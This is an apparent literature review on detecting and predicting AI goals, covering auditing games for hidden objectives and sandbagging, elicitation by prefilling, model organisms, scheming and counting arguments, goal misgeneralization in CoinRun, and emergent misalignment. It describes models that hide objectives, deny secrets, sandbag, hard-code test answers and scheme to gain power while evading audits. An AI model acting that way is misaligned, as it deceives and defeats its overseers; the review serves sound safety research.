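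Gurnee and colleagues argue that these concepts make up something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain. A global workspace is a small set of representations available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing goes on separately. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place these concepts in a band of the model's intermediate layers.

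This set could help reveal a model's goals, because an aim might appear in it even when the model's answer leaves that aim out. But we can't tell from the set alone why a concept is in it. If "fraud" appears while a model reads a company's accounts, the model may be considering fraud, suspecting it, or reading a paragraph about it. And if most processing happens outside the set, as Gurnee and colleagues think, a tendency there could affect the model's behavior without ever appearing in the set.

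### Auditing games

It is hard to tell whether a tool finds hidden goals in ordinary models, because nobody knows what goals those models have. Researchers get around this by planting a known goal in a model and asking people who haven't been told the goal to find it.

The best-known of these games is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Sam Marks and colleagues. They trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the reward models that score answers, and not to admit doing so. Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Some of the successful investigators used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

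This game, often cited as a success for looking inside networks, shows that more access helps, but not how much of the benefit came from examining the network and how much from reading its training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. That team could not see the weights either.

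*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game in which one team tried to find which of ten models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than they could. Questioning the models from outside was not enough. Some methods that examine a model's internals looked promising, but the researchers tried several of them only after learning which models were sandbagging, and they warn that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked in the game. They could not estimate success rates from one team and ten models.

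### When asking worked as well or better

Automated auditors can repeat such games many times. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying it. One gave hints about a word such as "gold" but never said it. Another followed an instruction hidden in a simple code. The third answered as though it knew whether the user was a man or a woman. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret.

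In ordinary conversations, the guesser usually did better when it also saw words or features read from the secret-keeper's activations. Readings from the original model, before it had learned the secret, barely helped, so the useful signal came from the secret itself. When the guesser asked for the secret directly, the secret-keeper's readings still helped in two of the three settings.

But a much cruder method, called prefilling, worked better. Cywiński and colleagues wrote the opening of the model's reply, with words such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. With prefilling, or a similar method in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation, the guesser found the coded instruction or the user's gender more than 90 per cent of the time. Neither method uses the model's activations. Both methods, like the internal tools, did much worse on the secret word, which training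 had strongly discouraged the model from writing.

A plausible reason looking inside did not do better is that a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, so the secret may not be in its activations at the time. Internal tools read what a network is using at the moment, so researchers still have to find a question that makes it use what they are looking for.

*AuditBench* is a larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of a language model with 70 billion weights. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They planted each in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it or with documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which made 56 models in all. An automated investigator, run by the model Claude Haiku 4.5,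 questioned each of them and ended with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any of the guesses was right. With 16 runs for each model, every tool had 896 chances:

| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Text for the model to continue, from a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model's version of the user's next message, with prompts from a helper | 53.2% |
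| Prefilled openings for the model's answers, from a helper | 51.6% |
| Results of a general automated audit | 30.9% |
| Answers from the model after changing its activations to favour honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work without examining the network's internals. Much of their advantage came from the helper model, which produced many varied prompts. Without it, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator rarely used them.

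Tools that read or change activations did help with some models. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing, the average success rate was 46.9 per cent with the five internal tools and 40.2 per cent with chat alone. One model in this group was sceptical about regulating AI, but expressed this only when a conversation turned to particular laws. With chat alone, the investigator found this behaviour in one run out of 16. When a sparse autoencoder showed features related to regulation and criticism of governments, the investigator asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with another internal tool, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 using prefilling with a helper.

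The internal tools stopped helping on models with stronger training against confessing, where they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone, on average. The hardest group was the models that had this stronger training and had learned from demonstrations. On those models, no tool, internal or external, beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

The investigator also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles. Steering models towards honesty made the investigation worse, because the steered models confessed to faults they did not have and the investigator pursued them. A more capable investigator might do better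 with the same evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow. So far, internal tools are most useful for suggesting what to ask, and an auditor still needs the answers to those questions to tell whether the suggestions were right.

The scoring also makes every method look better than it is. The investigator knows that there is something to find, gets ten guesses, and needs only one to be correct. An auditor of an ordinary model would have to decide whether any of ten suspicions was true, with no guarantee that one was.

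### How realistic is a planted goal?

Most of the behaviours planted in *AuditBench* are habits. A model can always flatter users without representing being liked as an outcome and choosing its words to bring it about. An investigator who correctly names the habit has therefore found a behavioural goal, or just a tendency, but has not established an inner goal. One of the 14 behaviours comes closer to an inner goal, since the model is meant to steer conversations so that users become attached to it, but the investigator still succeeds just by describing what the model does.

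Planting also leaves marks that ordinary training might not. Researchers usually do it by fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples that all concern the same thing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that this shifts the model's activations in a consistent direction, even on unrelated text. Comparing the model with its original and amplifying the difference often reveals what the fine-tuning was about. The traces weaken if the training data also includes unrelated material. For an early draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their secret-keeping models without such material, and the internal tools seemed unrealistically effective. They retrained both with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related data, which gave the more modest results above.

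Methods that don't look inside a model can also benefit when its behaviour has been planted. In *AuditBench*, giving a model text to continue worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, succeeding in over 80 per cent of runs. A model fine-tuned on 40,000 documents about its own odd behaviour may well produce another such document when given a blank page. A model whose goal emerged from years of customer ratings would have no such documents to reproduce.

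The size of the problem became clearer in July 2026, when Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues published *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods for each quirk, adjusted so that the models showed it about equally often, and tested four internal tools, including the Jacobian lens. The tools' results varied widely between training methods, though they should have been about equally good on all seven if the tools measured what a model had learned regardless of how it had learned it. A training method that made one quirk easy to find often did not do so for another quirk or another tool.

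Two of their findings are discouraging. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers planted them more realistically, by mixing them into data from the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards. Quirks that a model picked up by imitating another model's answers were harder still to find, generally by a wide margin, and developers now commonly train models this way. But the models had only about a billion weights each, and the quirks were trivial, so the experiment is better evidence that the existing tests are unreliable than of how the tools would perform on a large model with a serious hidden goal.

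Planting a behaviour in a model can make the auditor's job too easy, but Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that it can also make the job harder. The published success rates therefore cannot be treated as upper limits. Fine-tuning often damages a model in ways unrelated to the planted behaviour. They re-examined a set of models that follow a hidden rule, for instance about whether to buy a car, and that a previous team had trained to answer only yes or no. The models kept 85.7 per cent of the original model's score for chat, but only 46.7 per cent of its score for how natural its written reasoning was.

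Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models more gently. The logit lens improved most on the ones that recovered most of their general knowledge and ability to chat. They also found that, among 19 of the quirky models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the lens showed quirks more clearly in models with better general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). One possible reason is that a damaged model no longer represents things in the way the lens relies on. These results are correlations across small models and mainly concern one tool.

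A published success rate might therefore be too high, if narrow training left an obvious trace, or too low, if narrow training broke something the tool relies on. Nobody yet knows which error is larger for a goal that arises in ordinary training. The internal evidence is strongest for the maze and Sokoban networks, which did acquire their targets and plans in ordinary training, but the researchers could see the cheese and the boxes before they looked inside those networks.

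## Can a model's goals be predicted from its training without a biological comparison?

Researchers looking inside a language model need some idea of which goals they might find, and they can get one by reasoning about its training. Training strengthens some computations in a network and weakens others, and researchers can ask which ones it favours without claiming anything about genes or ancestors.

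### Selection through behaviour

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research calls its version of this idea the behavioural selection model. It treats an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, computations inside the AI that influence its actions. One example is a circuit that makes a robot more likely to grab trash when there is some nearby. A pattern has a lot of influence if the AI would often act differently without it.

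Reinforcement learning changes a pattern's influence by way of the actions it causes:

1. Trash comes into view, and the trash-grabbing pattern makes the robot more likely to grab it.
2. The robot grabs the trash.
3. The reward rule scores the result.
4. If the score is better than usual, gradient descent strengthens the circuits that made the action more likely, including the trash-grabbing pattern. If the score is worse than usual, it weakens them.

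Suppose a pattern of strength a makes the robot grab with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). Grabbing earns a reward r, and doing nothing earns zero. The average reward is rp, and its slope with respect to a is rp(1 − p). At a = 0, the robot grabs half the time. If r is 1, the slope is 0.25, and one step with a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of grabbing to about 56 per cent. If the object is a guest's coat and r is −1, one step from the same starting point with the same learning rate lowers the probability to about 44 per cent.

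The calculation depends on what the robot did and the reward it received, but not on why it acted. The robot might have acted by reflex, because it wanted a clean floor, or because it expected a reward. Redwood calls a pattern a motivation if it favours actions that it predicts will lead to some outcome, so only the last two are motivations.

To find out which motivations training favours, one can draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A simple one for the robot is:

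motivation → actions → clean floor → reward → influence once people use the robot → later events

A motivation is fit, in Redwood's sense, if it leads to actions that increase its own influence. The model finds three kinds of motivation about equally fit:

- **Fitness-seekers** want reward, or something closely tied to it, such as continued influence.
- **Schemers** want something that their influence could bring about later, so they behave well in training to get that influence.
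- **Kludges** are mixtures of narrower drives, such as grabbing trash and leaving coats alone, that together produce high-scoring actions.

A robot that wants a clean floor and a robot that wants reward will do equally well in training only if the reward always matches how clean the floor is. If a camera does the scoring and a robot can earn full marks by covering the lens, the robot that wants reward will do better.

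*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023), a report on whether AIs might perform well in training to gain power later, gives a similar list of possible goals for an AI that developers reward for collecting gold coins. The AI might value the coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself. Or it might value something unrelated, such as having as many paperclips as possible in the distant future, and collect coins because doing well in training seems a good way to gain power.

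### Getting from a list to a prediction

All these motivations can lead to the same actions in training, much as models that rated food by nourishment or by sweetness had the same loss. To predict which motivation training will produce, we need to know what else affects the result.

Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons why a goal's simplicity might matter. A simple goal might take up fewer weights and leave more for the task, which would improve the score. Or gradient descent might tend to find simple solutions even when the score is the same. He compares the second case to a buyer determined to get the cheapest house who also has some other preferences that nobody understands well. Price is probably the best guide to what the buyer will choose, but it won't help if several houses tie for cheapest.

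Schemers may have simpler goals, since almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, including a very simple one. But a schemer also has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and watch for chances to stop behaving. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning outweighs any advantage from a simpler goal. That advantage may be small anyway, because a capable AI, whatever its goal, has to represent concepts such as honesty and reward.

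Whether an AI develops a long-term goal before or after it understands that it is in training could also matter. Before it understands this, a long-term goal that makes it sacrifice reward will lower its score, and training will weaken that goal. Once it understands, the same goal can motivate it to score well. Carlsmith worries that the easiest way for training to improve the AI's score might then be to turn it into a schemer. However, gradient descent works in small steps, and there may be no path to scheming on which every step improves the score.

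If drives that form early tend to last, we should expect a robot that likes grabbing trash. If training removes every drive that ever reduces reward, we should expect one that wants reward or one that schemes. Redwood's model helps show which assumptions each prediction depends on, but it can't show which assumptions are true.

### Selection theorems

Wentworth hopes to replace some of these assumptions with proofs. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), he proposes looking for theorems about the agents that a kind of selection produces in a broad class of environments. The selection could be natural selection, training, or competition for profit. A theorem might establish what parts an agent has, how those parts interact, or how they relate to the physical system.

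His follow-up, *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, includes the Kelly criterion, a result about gambling. It applies to agents that make a series of independent bets and can stake up to their whole wealth each time. In the long run, those that maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth at each bet are certain to achieve the highest growth rate.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. An agent that stakes a fraction f of its wealth on each toss has an average growth rate of

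g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

This is highest at f = 0.2. If 60 of the next 100 tosses are heads, an agent that always stakes a fifth of its wealth ends up with about 7.5 times its starting wealth. One that always stakes half loses almost 97 per cent. An agent that stakes everything has the highest expected wealth, but it goes broke at the first tails. So if the richest agents survive, most of the survivors will have bet as though they valued the logarithm of wealth.

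This prediction about behaviour needs no biology, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. For instance, it would not hold if the market closed after a single toss and only the richest agent survived.

Wentworth also discusses coherence theorems. People often cite these as proof that an agent will choose strategies that are worse than others available to it unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility (the average value it places on outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem proves this. Wentworth defends the theorems but acknowledges that they usually have unstated assumptions, such as a resource that works like money and an agent with no internal state.

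### What competence requires

More recently, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model that predicts the effects of its actions. They also show how to extract this model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot's grip works 70 per cent of the time, and before making 100 attempts it must choose between two goals, succeeding at most k times or succeeding more than k times. A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. The value of k at which it switches shows roughly how reliable its grip is.

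If P is the true probability of some effect and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle. The agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when n is 101, and a tenth of that when n is 10,001. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of a finite environment with fixed rules and chooses its actions without randomness. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have a world model.

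Later papers, including *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), have relaxed these conditions. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average, and also proves a result about memory. For example, an agent might look inside a box and later have to bet on whether a scoop will bring anything up. If the box was full, "yes" wins 90 per cent of the time, and if it was empty, "no" does. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases can win only half its bets on average across the two, so one that does much better must remember what it saw.

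These theorems support fairly specific predictions about capable systems, but not about their goals. Richens and colleagues take the agent's goal as given and work out its world model. Inferring a goal is a different problem that requires knowing both the agent's behaviour and its world model. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. So if a clean floor and reward always occur together in training, the agent could be pursuing either one.

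### The same behaviour from different insides

Even with a theorem about optimal behaviour, we might not know much about how a system works. A gambler who has never heard of logarithms can do as well as any agent on the 60 per cent coin by following the rule "always bet a fifth of your money". Similarly, a noughts-and-crosses player can play perfectly by looking up its moves in a table.

Wentworth calls this the agent-like structure problem. As he explains in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), he wants a proof that any system that reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small range of outcomes is very likely to contain two parts:

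- a world model, which takes in observations and which the rest of the system can consult;
- a search process, which takes in a problem and returns a plan for solving it.

Each part must be largely separate from the rest of the system. Wentworth gives no credit for proving that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts. By that standard, extracting a world model from an agent's choices doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't show that the model is a separate part of the agent.

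One reason to expect such a structure is that it can be much smaller than a table of moves. A table for noughts and crosses needs only a few thousand entries, but one for chess would be too big for any computer to store, while a program that searches for moves can be short. The Sokoban network also developed circuits for building routes during ordinary training, although nobody gave it a planner.

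Alex Flint, commenting on Wentworth's post, suggested a possible counterexample, a computer that waits a day and then uses a software flaw to take over other computers across the internet. It has a large effect on distant machines but contains no world model or planner. Another commenter replied that this isn't reliable steering, since it stops working once someone fixes the flaw, whereas a planner could look for another flaw. Wentworth agreed that reliability should be part of how the problem is defined.

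Flint's other example is harder to dismiss. An AI could generate many possible models of the world, adjust its plan slightly for each one according to how well that model fits the evidence, and then discard the model. It would eventually reach the same plan as an AI with a separate world model, but its overall beliefs wouldn't be stored anywhere. Flint thought it would be interesting to show that the most efficient version of such a system keeps its world model separate from its planning.

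In 2022, Wentworth was still looking for a proof. A proof would give researchers better reason to look for a search process inside a capable network, but they would still have to find out what problem that process was solving.

### Counting goals

Some researchers try to estimate what an AI will want by counting the goals that fit its training. The broadest version of this counting argument is that far more of these goals are unintended than intended, so an AI will probably end up with one its developers did not intend. Carlsmith discusses a version about scheming, in which an AI performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power. If training rewards collecting gold coins, only a few goals would lead an AI to collect them for their own sake or for the reward, but an enormous number could lead it to collect them as part of such a plan. If training is equally likely to produce any of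 these goals, it will almost certainly produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts that it works. Most arrangements of car parts aren't cars, but factories still build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. If there are 2^100 schemers for every non-schemer, and each training step can halve the number of possibilities, 100 steps are enough to cancel the schemers' numerical advantage. A large training run has far more steps than that.

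He gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument, which he admits is informal. The argument is that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so without a good reason to think training avoids them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. In 2023, he put the probability at about 25 per cent that training a somewhat better-than-human AI with standard methods would produce a schemer, provided that the AI had goals and understood its situation.

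Belrose and Pope reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), because the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so almost every function that fits the examples gives wrong answers to nearly all the other problems, yet the network learned to solve problems it had not seen. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that did very well on their training data and no better than chance on new data, so bad solutions exist, but ordinary training avoids them.

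Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities this rule gives can depend on how we describe the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns a circle, an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle, and a random straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the two points at random, 1/2 if we choose a random distance along a radius for the line's midpoint, and 1/4 if we choose the midpoint at random from the whole disc. Likewise, "a random goal" is not well defined until someone specifies how training chooses it.

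### What should we count?

Evan Hubinger and others replied that the addition example counts functions when it should count sets of weights. Training produces a set of weights, and many different sets can implement the same simple function. Counting weights gives simple functions a large share of the total, so the argument no longer predicts that networks fail to generalise.

A toy network with 30 bits of storage illustrates this. A goal that takes 5 bits to specify leaves 25 free, so 2^25 settings produce it. Suppose the intended goal takes 5 bits and there are 1,000 unintended goals that take 12 bits each. About 11 per cent of the settings that produce any of these goals then produce the intended one. If the unintended goals take 20 bits each, the figure is 97 per cent. The number of unintended goals is the same in both cases, so the result depends on how complex they are compared with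 the intended goal. Nobody knows how many bits each goal takes in a real network, or whether gradient descent favours short descriptions to this extent.

Hubinger's reply answers the comparison to addition, but it doesn't show that training will probably produce a schemer. A commenter under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* asked what counting possibilities can still show once some are much more likely than others. If a coin lands heads 600 times out of 1,000, almost every possible value for its probability of heads is wrong, yet we can be confident that the probability is close to 0.6.

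The same discussion also covered how schemers differ from networks that fail to generalise. Testing on new examples exposes a network that has only memorised its training examples, but not a capable schemer, which also answers the new ones correctly in order to pass. More test data therefore doesn't rule out scheming, and the success of ordinary networks on new data is only weak evidence against it. This applies only to an AI that can already plan and deceive well, and the extra reasoning this takes may make such an AI less likely to arise.

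Belrose and Pope also deny that training picks a goal from a list and attaches it to a general planner. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many possible plans, scores each by its risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the lowest-scoring one. They do not expect this system to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, however many plans it considers. They think it would find plans that fool the scoring, such as cleaning the operating room forever without operating on anyone. The example is a good reason not to assume that every inner objective leads to clever plots, but a hospital that never operates would still be a serious failure.

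They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Showing that one argument for scheming fails does not justify such a low figure. They also argue that networks tend towards short chains of reasoning and outputs that change gradually with the input. Both tendencies would make scheming less likely, but nobody has measured how strong they would be in an AI capable of scheming. Counting alone doesn't support any particular probability either, because the probability depends on what training tends to produce.

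### What these methods predict that evolution does not

The behavioural selection model includes possibilities that could not have been found by studying the human case. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not have pursued it directly or behaved well in order to be selected. An AI that understands its training could do either. Someone reasoning only from the example of contraception would expect an AI to want things that accompanied reward in training, and might not check whether it wants the reward itself.

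Developers could also use the model to design experiments. Suppose they convincingly tell the cleaning robot that it will now earn reward for leaving trash on the floor. A robot that wants reward should stop cleaning at once, while one that likes grabbing trash should carry on until further training changes it. A schemer may also stop, if it thinks that obeying the new rule will help it keep its influence. To distinguish it from a robot that wants reward, developers would also need to see what each does when it believes that nobody will score or retrain it again. A capable schemer would have good reason to doubt developers who told it this.

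## Have trained models behaved as the evolution argument predicts?

According to the argument from human evolution, a trained model in a situation that its training did not include will often stay competent but pursue something its developers did not want. Researchers have seen this in several experiments. Other views also allow for failures, so how much these experiments support the argument depends on what those views would have led us to expect.

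### Squirrels and birth control

Belrose and Pope claim that even black-box methods seem to be enough to make AI systems behave well. Soares's *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies with the squirrel comparison mentioned earlier. He argues that nobody expects ordinary squirrels to invent birth control, so their failure to do so is not substantial evidence about cleverer squirrels.

He is right about the squirrels. An observation favours one theory over another only if it is more probable under the first. One theory might be that cleverer squirrels would use birth control, and another that they would keep having as many young as they could. Ordinary squirrels have no birth control under either theory, so watching them gives us no evidence about which is true.

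This defence covers only behaviour that both theories predict. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain where the predictions differ. An AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with odd drives that usually coincide with helpfulness will both be helpful in typical cases. Yudkowsky and Soares say we have to look at edge cases, especially strange and high-pressure ones, to tell the two apart.

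If finding bad behaviour in edge cases is evidence that AIs have odd drives, then finding none after a thorough search is evidence against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thorough search has a 90 per cent chance of finding bad behaviour if AIs have odd drives, and a 60 per cent chance if they are basically helpful but imperfect. Someone who initially thinks the two equally likely should raise the probability of odd drives to 60 per cent if the search finds bad behaviour, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, and lower it to 20 per cent if the search finds none, because 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2.

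Yudkowsky and Soares add that today's language models may be a poor guide to superintelligence, since a new kind of algorithm, or AIs that modify themselves, could make everything we have learned out of date. That may be true, but it weakens the evidence from models that behave badly as much as the evidence from models that behave well.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory can't be tested. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they ask for a theory of training that makes testable predictions about existing systems, not for a demonstration of a hostile superintelligence. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never came up in training, often with new tools, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues think the theory would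 most naturally predict such plots.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that we could doubt anybody's motives in this way. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be trying to poison the office, but we assume generosity unless we have specific evidence of a plot.

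The cookie example is weaker than it looks. We trust the coworker because we have long experience of people, including people who could have poisoned us and didn't, but we have no such experience of AIs that could overpower us. Also, no one shaped the coworker by rewarding them for cookies millions of times.

A forum commenter who signs as S.K. answers the point about plots more directly, arguing that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model that tried would gain nothing. A theory that AIs will turn on us once they can win does not predict that they will try while they are sure to lose. This is fair, but someone who explains the absence of plots by saying that AIs are sensible enough not to try can't easily treat clumsy blackmail in a test as just what the theory predicts.

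The best answer to the charge that the evolution argument is unscientific is that a theory can only be tested against a rival that predicts something different. If two forecasters agree that tomorrow will be dry but disagree about next month, tomorrow's weather can't show which of them is right, but that doesn't make either forecast unscientific. The optimists' claim that much more capable AIs will stay friendly is just as hard to test today. But the evolution argument also claims that ordinary training produces proxies for the objective that stop matching it in new situations, and researchers have tested this on small models.

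The charge does succeed against Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence in their conclusion. They write, in a passage quoted by Barnett and colleagues, that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however developers train it. Someone who understands training well enough to be almost certain of a distant outcome should be able to predict some surprising things about nearer ones. Kraus (2025) takes a more moderate view in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He thinks their book's thesis is unproven, but also that it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

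### What the rival views predict

The table compares the predictions of the evolution argument as Yudkowsky and Soares use it, the breeding comparison, and Pope's view that evolution is no guide to machine learning. We can then score the evidence against these predictions.

| View | In a situation unlike training | After developers add the missing cases | As abilities grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | The model competently pursues something that used to accompany success, which is hard to name in advance | Those cases improve, but similar problems remain elsewhere | The gap widens |
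| Selective breeding | It does well on what developers measured and may do badly on what they did not | The fault shrinks, provided someone noticed it | It depends on whether the tests keep up |
| Pope's view | It does what its data and rewards reinforced, which developers can learn to predict | Its behaviour changes with the data | Evolution gives no reason to expect a wider gap |

In a comment under Soares's post, Pope wrote that drawing conclusions about machine learning from evolution is "only slightly less absurd" than drawing conclusions about cheesy humour from dairy products. He also predicted that developers will get an aligned AI before one that could destroy civilisation, arguing that human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions.

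Barnett and colleagues expect much the same, because they think gradient descent resembles learning in the brain more than it resembles evolution. They argue that a person who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will almost certainly come to condemn it too, so "you do get what you train for". But upbringing may predict what people say they value better than what they do. Medieval merchants who grew up in a culture that condemned interest often disguised it as something else, such as a favourable exchange rate. S.K. objects that many people raised to condemn extramarital sex have it anyway.

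Pope's view is also hard to test. If a model misbehaves, he can say that something in its training reinforced the behaviour, and he will usually be right. His view can be proven wrong only if someone uses a model's training to predict its behaviour before observing it.

### A coin in the usual place

One of the closest matches to the evolution argument comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. An agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and five co-authors trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training, they moved the coin to random places. The agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

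An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often, so its success rate can mislead. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13 per cent of the time, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava may explain the 3.63-point difference.

The failure was easy to repair. When Langosco and his co-authors put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. A rough calculation shows why so few levels might be enough. Suppose an agent that always runs right gets a misplaced coin 55 per cent of the time. It then misses 10 points in 45 per cent of the levels with a misplaced coin, an average loss of 0.02 × 0.45 × 10 = 0.09 points a level over all its training. This is less than 1 per cent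 of the available reward, but going for the coin doesn't reduce the reward in the other levels, so training doesn't discourage it.

Later researchers repeated the result from *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that the training levels did not have to cover every case. Agents that had seen the coin only in the rightmost fifth of the level could find it anywhere. But the maze agents from the original paper kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

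The original experiments also showed how hard it can be to predict which proxy an agent will learn. Langosco and his co-authors trained one agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, although going for lines would have fitted its training equally well. In CoinRun, the part of the agent that chose its moves and the part that estimated future reward had learned different proxies, one favouring a direction and the other a place, so even in this small system no single goal had replaced the coin.

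Langosco and his co-authors themselves make the comparison with evolution. The failure fits the evolution argument well, but a breeder would have expected it too, since nobody had checked what the agents did when the coin was elsewhere. Pope could point out that nothing in the training data favoured the coin over the right-hand end. The experimenters had also deliberately put the coin at the right-hand end every time in training, so the result shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

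The repair is slightly better evidence for deciding between the views. A breeder would expect it, and it counts against the idea that training goes wrong no matter how it is done. A defender of the evolution argument can fairly reply that the researchers already knew which case was missing.

### Insecure code and unrelated lies

In 2025, researchers reported that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code, without telling the user it was insecure, also began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The fine-tuned model did worse on all six tests. Its score for deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, and its misalignment on a test of truthfulness rose by 19.5 points.

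Other models were less affected. Of 12 openly available models in the same work, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and the largest version of Qwen3 (235 billion) showed the effect consistently. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by contrast, describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from how researchers measure the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the measured amount of misalignment changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at everything, which may look like malice, so the paper compares each harmful fine-tuning dataset with a matched harmless one.

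Superficial features of the data, such as answer length, also affect how a model behaves. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but that this effect depended largely on the length of the answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make a model misaligned, realign it, and make it misaligned again. A model with a lasting new goal would presumably not switch so easily.

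One possible explanation is that fine-tuning brings out a character the model could already imitate. Language models learn from text by all sorts of people, including some who deceive others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a set of directions in the model's activations that existed before the fine-tuning. This resembles the Alice and Bob experiment, in which rewarding one part of a pattern of behaviour also produced the rest.

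A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model initially writes as a malicious programmer 1 per cent of the time and as a conscientious one otherwise. The malicious programmer produces insecure code 90 per cent of the time and the conscientious one 5 per cent, so the malicious one is 18 times as likely to produce any given insecure example. If the model updated its estimate of who was writing by Bayes' rule, the malicious programmer's share would rise to about 15 per cent after one insecure example and 77 per cent after two. Real fine-tuning is slower and messier. A model could also learn to write insecure code as a separate skill instead, and nobody has settled why models often don't.

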